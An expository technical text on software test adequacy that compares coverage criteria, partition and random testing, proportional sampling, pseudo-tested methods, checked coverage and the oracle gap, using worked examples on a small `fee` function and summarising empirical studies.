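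Suppose a tester draws one input at random from each subdomain. `fee` has three blocks of code (everything up to the decision, `f = 0`, and `return f`) and three edges between them. The tester therefore draws three inputs for all-nodes and three for all-edges. The table gives the chance of detecting two different mistakes, each of which has a single failure-causing input:

| Mistake in the program under test | Failure-causing input | All-nodes | All-edges |
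|---|---|---|---|
| `total > 50` | (50, non-member) | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| `total >= 49` | (49, non-member) | 1.7% | 1.3% |

All-edges subsumes all-nodes, but it is less likely to detect the second mistake. In that version of the program, 151 of the 200 inputs run `f = 0`, including the failure-causing one, and 49 skip it. For all-nodes, the tester draws twice from all 200 inputs and once from the 151, so every draw has a chance of finding the fault. For all-edges, the tester draws twice from the 151 and once from the 49, none of which can reveal the fault.

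### Covers and properly covers

Frankl and Weyuker looked for relations between criteria that were more closely tied to fault detection than subsumption is. Under one of these, criterion A covers criterion B if each of B's subdomains is the union of some of A's. All-edges covers all-nodes in this version of `fee`, since the 151 inputs and the 49 inputs together make up all 200.

A properly covers B if all of B's subdomains can be built this way using each entry in A's list at most once. All-edges does not properly cover all-nodes, because the full set of 200 appears twice in the all-nodes list. Building it twice would take two copies of the set of 49, and all-edges has only one.

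In *Provable improvements on branch testing* (1993), Frankl and Weyuker state that if A properly covers B, and a tester draws one test independently at random from each subdomain, the suite for A is at least as likely to detect a fault as the suite for B. In the simplest case, one of B's subdomains splits into subdomains of A that don't overlap. The share of failure-causing inputs in the whole is an average of the shares in the parts, so at least one part has a share at least as high as the whole. Drawing one test from every part is therefore at least as likely to detect a fault as drawing one from the whole. The same argument applies to all of B's subdomains together, because each entry in A's list of subdomains is used only once.

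The definition is enough to work out which of the familiar pairs qualify:

| Pair | Does the first properly cover the second? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All-uses, all-p-uses | Yes | The first list contains the whole of the second. |
| All-p-uses, branch | Yes, if the program always sets a variable before testing it | The inputs that produce an outcome are the union of those that reach it from each definition of a tested variable. |
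| Condition/decision, branch | Yes | The first list contains the whole of the second. |
| Multiple-condition, branch | Yes | Each combination of conditions belongs to exactly one outcome of the decision. |
| Multiple-condition, condition/decision | No | For *A or B*, the combination FF would have to serve for "*A* is false", "*B* is false" and "the decision is false". |
| All-edges, all-nodes | No | `fee` is a counterexample. |
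| All-du-paths, all-uses | No | An input may reach a use only by repeating a loop, which puts it outside every subdomain of all-du-paths. |

MC/DC doesn't generally fit this scheme, because it requires matched pairs of tests rather than one test from each of several fixed sets.

The guarantee does not control for suite size. If A properly covers B, its list is at least as long as B's, so the tester draws at least as many inputs for it. For *A or B*, multiple-condition coverage takes four draws and branch coverage takes two, and the extra draws could account for much of multiple-condition coverage's advantage. Testers also rarely draw a separate input for each goal, since one test usually meets many goals.

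Hong Zhu proved in 1996 that, under a different procedure, subsumption alone guarantees that the stronger criterion is at least as likely to detect a fault. In this procedure, a tester draws random inputs from the whole input space and stops when the suite is adequate. For any sequence of inputs, the tester satisfies the weaker criterion no later than the stronger one, so the stronger criterion's suite contains every test in the weaker criterion's suite. Any advantage comes only from the tests added after the tester satisfies the weaker criterion.

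## Partition testing compared with random testing

A coverage criterion divides a program's inputs into subdomains, one for each goal, and requires at least one test from each. Random testing ignores the subdomains and draws the same number of tests from the whole set of inputs. Textbooks of the late 1970s disagreed about which was better. Glenford Myers thought random testing was probably the poorest way to design tests, while Thayer, Lipow and Nelson recommended it for the final testing of a program. This disagreement led to two decades of simulations and proofs, as Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) recount in *Proportional sampling strategy*.

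The mathematics is simplest when the subdomains form a partition, meaning every input belongs to exactly one subdomain. The two outcomes of the decision in `fee` form a partition, and so do the paths through any program. The subdomains of line coverage usually overlap, since every input runs the first line. Researchers use "partition testing" loosely for any method that divides the inputs into subdomains and samples each one, even when the subdomains overlap.

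### The probability of at least one failure

Let θ be the program's failure rate, the share of its inputs that cause a failure. A random test passes with probability 1 − θ, so *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ

For partition testing, let θᵢ be the failure rate within subdomain *i*, and nᵢ the number of tests the tester draws from it. Those tests all pass with probability (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ. Multiplying over the subdomains gives the probability that the whole suite passes, so the probability of at least one failure is:

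1 − ∏ (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ

Both formulas assume that the tester draws inputs uniformly at random with replacement and notices every failure. For a fair comparison, the nᵢ must add up to *n*.

In the faulty `fee`, with `total > 50`, the decision is true for 149 of the 200 inputs and false for 51. The only input that causes a failure, (50, non-member), is among the 51. One random test from each branch finds it with probability 1/51, or 2.0 percent, compared with 1 − (199/200)², or 1.0 percent, for two tests drawn at random from all 200 inputs.

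Random testing does better on the mistake `total >= 49`, where the only input that causes a failure is one of 151 in the larger branch. One test per branch finds it with probability 1/151, or 0.7 percent, while two random tests find it with probability 1.0 percent. Branch coverage therefore cuts the chance of finding this mistake by a third, although it doubles the chance of finding the other typing mistake.

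### Simulations that found little difference

Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, used simulations to compare random testing with path testing, which they treated as a kind of partition testing. They used 25 or 50 subdomains, with one test from each. Every subdomain had a random size and a random failure rate, which had a 2 percent chance of being above 98 percent and was otherwise below 4.9 percent. Partition testing had only a small advantage, even though nearly all the inputs in a subdomain behaved alike, which should have favoured it. In the simulations, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests. Because random tests require no analysis of the program, Duran and Ntafos suggested that random testing might often be more cost-effective.

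Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found it so counterintuitive that random testing did nearly as well as partition testing in earlier simulations that they repeated them. When they reran one of the original cases, partition testing found a failure 75 percent of the time and random testing 66 percent. They also varied the number of subdomains, the number of tests and the failure rates, and random testing was always at least 80 percent as effective as partition testing.

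They also worked out a simple case in which a random input is equally likely to fall in any of *k* subdomains. Partition testing takes one test from each, and does best if all the failures are in the same subdomain. If the overall failure rate is θ, that subdomain has a failure rate of *k*θ, which is also the probability that partition testing finds a failure. With 50 subdomains and a θ of 1 in 1,000, that probability is 5.0 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for 50 random tests. The gap is widest when every input in the subdomain fails. Partition testing is then certain to find a failure, while random testing finds one about 63 percent of the time when there are many subdomains.

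Hamlet and Taylor also questioned the simulations. On average, about 4 percent of all inputs failed, far more than anyone should expect in released software. A subdomain's size was also unrelated to its failure rate. When Hamlet and Taylor made random inputs less likely to fall in the subdomains with high failure rates, the relative effectiveness of random testing fell as low as 77 percent. Making the inputs within each subdomain behave more alike had little effect. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage only by sampling more heavily where failures are likely, which challenges coverage methods that treat all subdomains the same.

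### Proportional sampling

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, used mathematical analysis rather than simulation to show that partition testing can be much better or much worse than random testing, depending on how the failure-causing inputs are spread over the subdomains. For example, a program might have ten branches, nine of which handle rare errors, and a single fault in the branch that handles almost everything else. Running one test per branch tests the faulty branch only once. Nearly all of ten random tests would reach that branch, so if few of its inputs cause a failure, random testing is about ten times as likely to find the fault.

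Weyuker and Jeng also found that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure if all the subdomains are the same size and the tester takes the same number of tests from each. For `fee`, members and non-members form two subdomains of 100 inputs each. One test from each has a 1 percent chance of finding the mistyped comparison, compared with 0.9975 percent for two random tests.

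T.Y. Chen and Y.T. Yu extended the guarantee to subdomains of different sizes. In proportional sampling, a subdomain that holds 30 percent of the inputs gets 30 percent of the tests. If dᵢ is the size of a subdomain and *d* the number of all inputs, then nᵢ = *n* × dᵢ/*d*, and the probability that every test passes is:

∏ (1 − θᵢ)^(*n*dᵢ/*d*) = [∏ (1 − θᵢ)^(dᵢ/*d*)]ⁿ

The expression in square brackets is the geometric mean of the subdomains' pass rates, weighted by size. A geometric mean is never greater than the arithmetic mean with the same weights, which here is the overall pass rate, 1 − θ. So a proportional suite is no more likely than *n* random tests to miss every failure. The probabilities are equal only when all subdomains have the same failure rate.

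Chen and Yu later proved that no other allocation of tests has this guarantee for every program. Any other allocation gives some subdomain less than its share of tests, and all the failures might be in that subdomain.

The table shows the chance of finding each of the two typing mistakes with four tests:

| Allocation | `total > 50` | `total >= 49` |
|---|---|---|
| Four random tests | 1.99% | 1.99% |
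| Two from each branch | 3.88% | 1.32% |
| Three from the larger branch, one from the smaller | 1.96% | 1.97% |

Splitting the four tests three and one is as close to proportional as four tests can get. This split avoids the large loss in the second row but also misses the large gain, and it does very slightly worse than random testing in both columns. The guarantee holds only when the proportions are exact, which would take 200 tests for these branches.

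Simeon Ntafos pointed out in 1998 that exact proportional sampling can require an enormous number of tests. He also argued that it makes partition testing resemble random testing. In his simulations, going from 100 to 4,000 tests raised the probability of finding a failure only from 93 to 99.95 percent, which he did not think justified the extra tests.

Chen and colleagues replied that they recommend proportional sampling as a safe choice for testers who don't know where the failures are, and that they had never called it the best method. When exact proportions are impossible, a tester can start with one test per subdomain and then give each additional test to the subdomain with the lowest sampling rate. For `fee`, this produces the three-and-one allocation. They also noted that random testing can miss a small subdomain, and that the difference between 93 and 99.95 percent may matter a great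 deal in safety-critical software.

Ntafos's point about imitation is partly persuasive, because proportional and random suites produce the same number of failures on average, *n*θ. Proportional sampling only spreads the tests more evenly, which makes a suite with no failures less likely. Chen and colleagues report an experiment with planted faults that used the most finely divided form of the method, which takes one test from each of a set of equal-sized subdomains. This form did about 7.5 percent better than random testing on average, with results for individual programs ranging from no significant difference to 27 percent better.

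*PSALM* (2025) adapts proportional sampling to metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks relations between the results of several runs, such as that becoming a member never raises the delivery charge. It proves that the adapted method is also never worse than random selection.

### When failure rates are uncertain

*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) disputes some earlier conclusions that partition testing is inefficient. In *Partition testing vs. random testing*, Gutjahr (1999) found that earlier analyses had systematically favoured random testing by treating the failure rates as known. Testers do not know these rates, so Gutjahr modelled them as random variables. He found that if the rates are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing with *k* subdomains can be up to *k* times as likely as random testing to find a failure.

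For example, suppose the main branch of the ten-branch program handles 99.9 percent of inputs, and each branch independently has a 1 percent chance of being completely wrong. Ten random tests will almost certainly all run the main branch, so they have about a 1 percent chance of finding a failure. Testing each branch once raises that chance to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent.

Random testing was ten times better on this program when the only fault was a rare failure in the main branch. The better method therefore depends on where faults are likely to be. Gutjahr's assumption of equal expected failure rates is reasonable if a programmer is as likely to get an error handler wrong as the main calculation. It is less reasonable if the main calculation is much more complicated, and the failure rates are not independent if the branches share code. Chen and colleagues thought Gutjahr's results gave partition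 testing a sound basis, especially when subdomains differ greatly in size, but were also a reason to be careful with assumptions about failure rates.

The comparison also gives a failure in a rare branch the same weight as one that users encounter every day. This makes sense if the rare failure could be catastrophic. Hamlet and Taylor criticized partition testing but regarded it as the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to show up in random tests.

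### The cost of choosing tests

The comparison so far assumes that both methods run the same number of tests. In practice, a tool can often generate and run many random tests in the time it takes to analyse the program and create one systematic test. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculated how much extra time a systematic test can take before random testing becomes the better choice.

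One analysis compares random testing with an ideal systematic method that divides the inputs into *k* subdomains. Within each subdomain, either every input reveals the same error or none reveals any. The method runs one test from each subdomain, in random order, and each test takes *c* times as long as a random test. The goal is to sample subdomains that together contain a share *x* of all inputs. If every test passes, the program must be correct on at least that share.

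The calculation is easiest when the subdomains are all the same size:

1. The systematic method needs *xk* tests, which take *cxk* units of time.
2. After *n* random tests, the sampled subdomains contain on average about 1 − e^(−*n*/*k*) of the inputs. Random testing therefore needs about −*k* ln(1 − *x*) units of time to reach *x*.
3. The two times are equal when *c* = −ln(1 − *x*)/*x*.

This gives a *c* of about 2.6 for 90 percent of the inputs and about 4.7 for 99 percent. If a systematic test takes longer than that, random testing reaches the goal first.

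For subdomains of any size, Böhme and Paul derive an approximate upper limit on *c*, 1/(e*x*(1 − *x*)), where e is about 2.718. The limit is 4.1 for 90 percent of the inputs and 37 for 99 percent. So if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41 milliseconds to reach 90 percent sooner. The limit is loose, since in their simulations the true break-even point for 99 percent never exceeded 7.

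Systematic testing can be much slower per test than random testing and still match it when the goal is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time and many subdomains are tiny. In one simulation, most of the 1,000 subdomains each contained less than a millionth of the inputs. Random testing found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors in 10,000 tests, and the systematic method could take about 100 times as long per test and still find as many. Böhme and Paul also mention a branch that runs only if a variable equals 780234. If the variable is a 32-bit integer, a million random values have about a 0.02 percent chance of reaching it.

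Random testing progresses quickly at first, then slows as more of its tests fall in subdomains it has already sampled. Böhme and Paul therefore propose starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones once reaching a new subdomain at random is expected to take longer than running a systematic test. If the subdomains are equal in size and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one (*c* = 2), a tester would switch after sampling half of the subdomains.

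Real coverage criteria are less effective than this ideal method. Böhme and Paul explain in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, that a single branch can contain many of the ideal subdomains, and a suite with full branch coverage may miss some of them. In the faulty `fee`, for example, the smaller branch contains 50 inputs that pass and one that fails. A real systematic method would therefore usually have to take even less time per test than the ideal one to be as efficient as random testing.

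The time needed to check results favours systematic testing, because *c* is the ratio of total time per test, including checking. If a person needs a minute to work out each expected result, ten extra seconds of analysis per test makes *c* only about 1.2. Hamlet and Taylor acknowledged that random testing on a very large scale is impractical without an automatic oracle.

### What this means for coverage

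Coverage is most useful when failures fill a small subdomain. Chen and colleagues show that, with at least one test in every subdomain, the chance of finding a failure is at least as high as the highest failure rate in any subdomain. If a rarely used branch always crashes, a suite with full branch coverage will reveal the crash. But branch coverage groups inputs by the outcome of a decision, which doesn't ensure that failures are concentrated in a small group. Experiments are needed to measure how often they are in real programs, including experiments that compare coverage-guided with random selection of real tests. The properly-covers relation guarantees an advantage over a weaker criterion, but not over random testing with the same number of tests.

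Hamlet and Taylor suggest directing extra tests to code that developers have reason to distrust, which they call suspicion testing. Suspect code includes routines written by the least experienced programmer, routines that have failed before, and routines changed late in the project. A team could require several different tests of each branch in this code, or five times as many random tests as it takes to reach full branch coverage.

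Tests that concentrate on suspect code are good for finding failures, but they give little evidence of how often the program will fail in normal use. Hamlet and Taylor's standard for estimating that rate is random testing that follows the pattern of real use, although they consider it a theoretical ideal that is practical only in special cases. If about 4.6 million such tests all pass, there is 99 percent confidence that the program fails less than once in a million runs. One passing test from each of 100 subdomains gives high confidence only that it fails less than about once in 25 runs.

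## Why executed code can still be untested

If a branch always crashes, any test that runs it will fail. Most faults are harder to detect, and a test has to do four things to detect one:

1. Reach: the test runs the faulty code.
2. Infect: the fault puts the program into a wrong state, such as a comparison that comes out false when it should be true.
3. Propagate: the wrong state changes something a test can observe, such as a return value.
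4. Check: an oracle examines the wrong output and rejects it.

Coverage measures only whether tests reach the code. In the faulty version of `fee`, with `total > 50` in place of `total >= 50`, a test can fail to detect the fault at any of the other three steps:

| Test | Assertion | Infects | Propagates | Checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 to T3 (orders of 60 and 20) | the correct charge | no | no | – | pass |
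| (50, member) | equals 0 | yes | no | – | pass |
| (50, non-member) | is not `None` | yes | yes | no | pass |
| T4 (50, non-member) | equals 0 | yes | yes | yes | fail |

Only an order of exactly 50 infects the program's state, and for a member the `or` masks the mistake. For a non-member the program returns the wrong charge, but a test still passes if it asserts only that the result is not `None`, or if its author copied the expected value of 5 from the faulty program. The last two tests in the table run the same code, so every coverage tool gives them the same score.

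Androutsopoulos and colleagues studied how faulty states propagate in 30 programs, using more than 7 million test cases. For about one test input in ten, the faulty state did not reach a point where a test could observe it, according to *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018).

### Pseudo-tested methods

Deleting code and rerunning the tests can reveal code that the tests run but don't check. In *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016) did this for whole methods. Their example is a class that stores a number, starting at 0. The method `add` increases the number, and `isEven` returns whether it is even. A single test adds 6 and asserts that the number is even, which gives the class 100 percent line and branch coverage. If a programmer deletes the body of `add`, the number stays at 0. Since 0 is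 also even, the test still passes, so `add` is pseudo-tested.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the suite and record which tests execute each method.
2. Replace the body of one method. If the method returns nothing, leave the body empty. If it returns a number, a piece of text or a true-or-false value, make two versions that each return a fixed value, such as 0 and 1.
3. Run every test that executes the method.
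4. Classify the method as pseudo-tested if all of these tests pass on every version.

The researchers skipped constructors, empty methods and one-line methods that only read or set a value.

Under this procedure, a method counts as tested if even one test fails. T2 expects a charge of 5, so it fails if `fee` always returns 0 or always returns 1. `fee` therefore counts as tested, even though T1, T2 and T3 all miss the mistyped comparison. If all three tests asserted only that the result is not `None`, `fee` would be pseudo-tested.

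Niedermayr and colleagues analysed 14 open-source Java projects. Six were libraries with unit tests, which each run a small piece of code. The other eight were systems with system tests, which run a large part of the program and often check only the end result, such as a report or a log file.

| Type of test | Projects | Mean share of executed methods that were pseudo-tested | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
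| Unit | 6 | 11.4% | 1.9% to 18.9% |
| System | 8 | 35.5% | 6.4% to 71.4% |

The highest figure came from LittleProxy, where the tests ran 45 percent of the methods but, by the researchers' estimate, effectively tested only 13 percent. They concluded that method coverage is an acceptable indicator of effectiveness for unit tests but not for system tests. This makes sense, since a system test can run hundreds of methods that have no effect on the one output it checks. But the unit and system tests came from different projects, which may explain some of the difference. A comparison of unit and system tests for the same code would be more convincing.

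Vera-Pérez and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different tool on 21 Java projects, four of which were in the original study. Of the 28,808 methods they analysed, 2,540 (9 percent) were pseudo-tested. Every project had some, and the share ranged from 1 to 46 percent. The highest share was in SCIFIO, a library for scientific images. Most of its pseudo-tested methods write metadata into medical images, and no test checks that metadata.

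Projects with lower method coverage tended to have more pseudo-tested methods (correlation −0.67), so coverage gave some indication of how well a project's tests checked its code. Vera-Pérez and colleagues attribute the correlation to well-tested projects also having higher coverage.

They also planted ordinary mutants in the methods. In all 21 projects, tests killed a smaller share of the mutants in pseudo-tested methods than in the other covered methods. The difference was smallest in PDFBox, where tests killed 32 percent of the mutants in pseudo-tested methods and 68 percent in the others. In SCIFIO, the shares were 1 and 84 percent.

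Tests can kill some mutants in a method yet still pass when its whole body is removed. For example, one such method throws an exception if it receives fewer than two inputs, and every test gives it more than two. Deleting the check doesn't affect these tests, but a mutant that makes the condition always true crashes them because the method then always throws the exception.

To learn whether pseudo-tested methods reveal real problems, Vera-Pérez and colleagues picked out eight weaknesses in the tests of seven projects. Seven involved the oracle, and one was a missing input. For example:

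- A test in Commons Codec called a method on several pairs of names but had no assertion. When the researchers added one, they discovered that the first pair of names was wrong.
- A test in Commons IO wrote data to two outputs at once and asserted that they were equal. If the writing method did nothing, both outputs were empty and therefore still equal.

Developers accepted every fix the researchers submitted as code. But when the researchers reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the lead developers of three projects, the developers thought only 30 were worth more testing. These included methods that implement core features or check input. The developers were less interested in generated code, debugging messages, rarely used features and methods they considered trivial.

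Niedermayr and colleagues, who judged severity mainly from method names, got a less reassuring result. In 11 of their 14 projects, they rated more than half of the pseudo-tested methods as medium or high severity. The developers knew the code better, but they were judging whether another test was worth the effort, and a fault can matter without justifying that effort.

### Checked coverage

In *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage* (2011), Schuler and Zeller proposed a measure that counts a statement as covered only if it influences a value that an assertion checks. They developed it further in *Checked coverage* (2013).

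Checked coverage is the share of statements that appear in at least one dynamic backward slice, which is the set of statements that contributed to a value in one particular run. To compute a slice, a tool starts at the assertion and works backwards through a record of the run. It finds the statement that produced each value and the decision that caused each statement to run, repeating until it finds nothing new. The denominator excludes statements that can never appear in a slice, such as a declaration that gives a variable no value.

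In `fee`, T1 (60, non-member) runs all four statements in the function body. Its slice contains `return f`, `f = 0` and the decision, but not `f = 5`, because `f = 0` overwrites that value. T1 therefore has 75 percent checked coverage of the body. The slice for T2 (20, non-member) contains `f = 5` and `return f`, so the two tests together reach 100 percent.

The tests would still reach 100 percent if they asserted only that the result is not `None`, because the slice depends on which value the assertion checks, not on the condition that value must meet. Schuler and Zeller acknowledge this weakness, noting that a developer could raise the score by asserting that an object equals itself.

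Their main example is a parser in the Java library Jaxen. Its only test runs the parser on a list of inputs without checking the results, so it can fail only if the parser throws the wrong exception or fails to throw an expected one. The parser has 83 percent line coverage and 0 percent checked coverage. Adding an assertion that the result is not null raises checked coverage to 65 percent, although that assertion would pass for almost any wrong result.

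Schuler and Zeller measured seven open-source Java projects. In six, checked coverage was 17 to 34 percentage points below line coverage. The seventh, XStream, had a gap of 66 points (28 versus 94 percent), but this was largely a measurement error, because XStream manipulates memory in a way the slicing tool could not follow.

Slicing also misses decisions whose effect is to skip code. The decision in `fee` does not appear in T2's slice, because `f = 5` and `return f` run whether it is true or false. But T2 would fail if the decision wrongly evaluated to true. Checked coverage can therefore be too low as well as too high.

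### Removing and counting assertions

To test how weaker oracles affect the measures, Schuler and Zeller removed 25, 50 or 75 percent of the assertions from each project's tests, with 100 random selections for each percentage. When they removed 75 percent, checked coverage fell by an average of 36 percent of its original value and mutation score by 29 percent, while line coverage fell least.

"Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage" concludes that checked coverage is more sensitive than mutation score to missing assertions. That does not necessarily make it a better guide to fault detection. Test suites with all assertions removed have zero checked coverage by definition, but they still killed 54 percent of the mutants that the full suites killed, mostly because the mutants crashed the program.

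They also deleted the whole line when removing an assertion, including any call to the program inside it, so some tests ran less code as well as checking less. Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, avoided this problem by running each disabled assertion with the same arguments and discarding its result, so coverage stayed exactly the same. In all eleven of their Java projects, the suites detected fewer planted faults as the researchers disabled more assertions. With every assertion disabled, detection fell from 89 to 27 percent in Commons Codec and from 91 to 49 percent in Commons CLI. This is clear evidence that suites with identical coverage can differ greatly in how many faults they detect.

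In *Assertions Are Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2015), Zhang and Mesbah examined whether the number of assertions in a suite predicts how many mutants it kills. They built 6,700 suites from five Java projects with 5,892 tests and 24,701 assertions. For some suites, they kept every test and selected assertions at random, so that only the assertions varied. For others, they grouped tests by number of assertions and drew suites from each group, so that suites with similar numbers of tests had different numbers of assertions.

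Zhang and Mesbah (2015) found that a test suite's effectiveness at detecting faults correlated strongly with its number of assertions. It also correlated strongly with checked coverage (which they call assertion coverage), the share of statements that affect a value checked by an assertion. When they controlled for checked coverage, the correlation between line coverage and effectiveness fell sharply. This suggests that line coverage predicts fault detection partly because suites that run more code usually check more of it too.

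Some of the correlation with the number of assertions is unsurprising, because adding an assertion to a fixed set of tests can hardly make the suite kill fewer mutants. The number also doesn't measure what the assertions check. A hundred assertions that `fee` does not return `None` would all miss the mistyped comparison. Crashes can also kill mutants. In two of the five projects, assertions accounted for only 28 and 35 percent of the mutants killed, and crashes for the rest.

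### The oracle gap

A team can compare how much code its tests run with how much they check by subtracting mutation score from coverage. In *Mind the Gap*, Jain, Kalburgi and colleagues (2023) call this difference the oracle gap. T1, T2 and T3 have 100 percent line coverage of `fee` and a mutation score of 67 percent on the earlier set of mutants, so the gap is 33 percentage points.

Jain and colleagues compared the code that validates transactions in two cryptocurrencies:

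| Project | Line coverage | Mutation score | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Core | 98.7% | 75.9% | about 23 points |
| Algorand | 90% | 99.7% | about −10 points |

Bitcoin Core has higher coverage than Algorand but a lower mutation score. A project's mutation score can exceed its coverage because some lines produce more mutants than others. Tests that thoroughly check the complex calculations but never run the simple setup code can kill nearly all the mutants without covering all the lines.

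The same researchers studied files from 45 Java projects. Coverage explained 57 percent of the variation in mutation score between files across all lines, but only 2 percent across covered lines. The 57 percent figure is higher largely because a test cannot kill a mutant in a line it never runs, so a file with low coverage almost always has a low mutation score. Once tests run a line, the file's coverage barely predicts whether they would detect a change to it. The researchers sampled the mutants and did not remove equivalent ones, which probably added some noise to both figures.

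They also inspected all 26 files in their sample with coverage above 80 percent and a mutation score below 20 percent. At least 12 clearly lacked several assertions, and another 7 lacked one particular kind of assertion. The other 7 were false alarms, such as files where the mutants changed only log messages.

Language models now write test suites with such high coverage that coverage no longer distinguishes between them. Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, had ten model configurations write tests for 100 Python classes, using four prompts. Among the suites that ran, line and branch coverage were near 100 percent for every combination of model and prompt, and average mutation scores ranged from 90 to 96 percent across the ten configurations. The oracle gap was therefore small, which shows that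 high coverage and strong checking can go together, at least for individual classes.

A gap between two percentages does not tell a developer which statements need better tests. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2026), in *Where Tests Fall Short*, therefore define the oracle gap as a set of statements: those that tests execute but that do not affect whether any test passes. They compared three ways of finding these statements in 30 Java classes, whose tests covered 1,480 statements:

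- Dynamic slicing is the method behind checked coverage.
- Observational slicing deletes lines one after another and keeps each deletion that leaves the test results unchanged.
- Single-statement deletion applies the idea of pseudo-tested methods to one statement at a time, restoring each statement before trying the next.

| Method | Covered statements in the gap | Median mutation score in the gap | Median time per class |
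|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic slicing | 31% | 76% | 4.6 minutes |
| Observational slicing | 39% | 50% | 99 minutes |
| Single-statement deletion | 5% | 32% | 20 seconds |

The methods mostly placed different statements in the gap. Dynamic slicing put many statements there even though tests killed most of the mutants in them. Single-statement deletion found far fewer, but mutants were most likely to survive in those. They look like the best place for a developer with limited time to start, although 30 classes is a small sample.

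Rahman and colleagues looked for branches that tests execute without checking. For each branch outcome the tests covered, they forced the program to take the opposite branch and observed whether a test failed. The tests in their eleven projects covered 32,944 branch outcomes. Forcing the opposite outcome made a test fail for 80 percent of these. For 18 percent, it changed the path through the program but every test still passed, and the remaining 2 percent were unclear. Even among methods with every branch outcome covered, a third had at least one outcome that the researchers could reverse without making any test fail.

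They also compared their results with dynamic slicing on 8,419 branch outcomes. Slicing missed 4,763 outcomes whose reversal made a test fail. It also counted 482 outcomes as checked even though reversing them made no test fail, which was 19 percent of the outcomes it counted as checked. One of the 482 came from a check for a missing value in Commons Codec. The next method repeats the same check, so skipping the first one never changes the result.

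An undetected change does not always mean that an assertion is missing. Rahman and colleagues examined 22 of the undetected outcomes in detail:

| Explanation | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| The existing inputs give the same result either way, so a test needs a different input | 11 |
| The change affects the program's state but not the relevant result | 8 |
| The change has a visible effect that no test checks | 2 |
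| Measurement error | 1 |

One example of the need for different inputs is a method that should return true if two time intervals touch without overlapping. Its original test tries a touching pair and an overlapping pair. If the code wrongly decides that the overlapping pair touches, the separate check for overlap still makes the result false, much as `or member` masks the mistake in `fee`. A test with two intervals that are far apart detects the error without covering any new branch.

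In the earlier study by Vera-Pérez and colleagues, seven of the eight weaknesses involved the oracle. Both samples are small, and Vera-Pérez and colleagues chose theirs by hand, but the size of the code change probably explains some of the difference. Removing a whole method usually has visible effects, so if every test still passes, probably no assertion checks them. Reversing one branch is a much smaller change and may affect the result only for particular inputs.

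## Coverage and mutation score when suite size is held fixed

Suites with high coverage usually contain more tests than suites with low coverage. Adding a test to a suite never lowers its coverage or the number of faults it detects, so both tend to rise as the suite grows. Coverage and fault detection would therefore be correlated across suites of different sizes even if coverage predicted fault detection no better than the number of tests does.

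The four tests T1 to T4 for `fee` can form 15 suites. The table groups them by size and by branch coverage of the correct version. It shows how many in each group detect the mistyped comparison, which only T4 exposes.

| Tests in the suite | Detect the fault, 50% branch coverage | Detect the fault, 100% branch coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 4 | – |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
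| 4 | – | 1 of 1 |
| All sizes | 4 of 8 (50%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |

Over all sizes, the suites with full branch coverage do slightly better, but only because they are larger on average. Among suites of two tests, and among suites of three, they do worse, because full coverage requires T2, the only test that makes the decision false, and including T2 leaves one fewer place for T4. Real programs rarely show such a clear reversal, but differences in suite size can still make coverage look more useful than it is.

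### Early experiments

In work published in 1991 and 1993, Frankl and Weiss tried to separate the effect of suite size from that of coverage. They used nine small Pascal programs, none longer than 78 lines, each with one existing fault. For each program they generated a large collection of tests, drew many random suites of a chosen size, and recorded each suite's coverage and whether it detected the fault. According to Inozemtseva and Holmes's summary, all-uses coverage was related to fault detection independently of size, but branch coverage was not.

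*Experiments on the Effectiveness of Dataflow- and Controlflow-Based Test Adequacy Criteria* (Hutchins, Foster and colleagues, 1994) used seven C programs of 141 to 512 lines. Ten people planted faults that resembled mistakes they had seen in practice. The researchers kept 130 faults that were neither too easy nor too hard to detect and dropped more than 160 others. Each program had a pool of 1,067 to 5,548 tests.

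For each faulty version, they built about 5,000 suites per criterion by picking tests at random from the pool and keeping each only if it raised coverage. They compared these suites with random suites of the same size. The table gives the results for edge coverage, a form of branch coverage that also counts the outcomes of conditions inside a decision.

| Edge coverage | Mean number of tests | Suites that detect the fault | Advantage over random suites of the same size | Extra tests random suites need to match |
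|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91–93% | 7.6 | 28% | 40% | 51% |
| 93–95% | 8.5 | 31% | 48% | 64% |
| 95–97% | 9.7 | 35% | 50% | 77% |
| 97–99% | 11.2 | 41% | 68% | 112% |
| 99–100% | 12.6 | 46% | 75% | 163% |

About 13 tests with nearly full coverage were as good at detecting the fault as about 33 random ones. Detection rose more steeply for data-flow coverage. Suites with 91 to 93 percent coverage detected the fault 20 percent of the time, no better than random suites of the same size. Suites with 99 to 100 percent coverage detected it 51 percent of the time, a 79 percent advantage over same-size random suites.

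This is good evidence that coverage can help independently of size, and that much of the benefit comes from the last few percentage points. But even the suites with nearly full coverage missed the fault about half the time, and these averages leave out 24 faults that fewer than one suite in eight detected. The suites were also unusual, because every test added coverage. The experiment shows that coverage is a good rule for picking tests from a pool, but it is weaker evidence that the ordinary suite with higher coverage is better at detecting faults.

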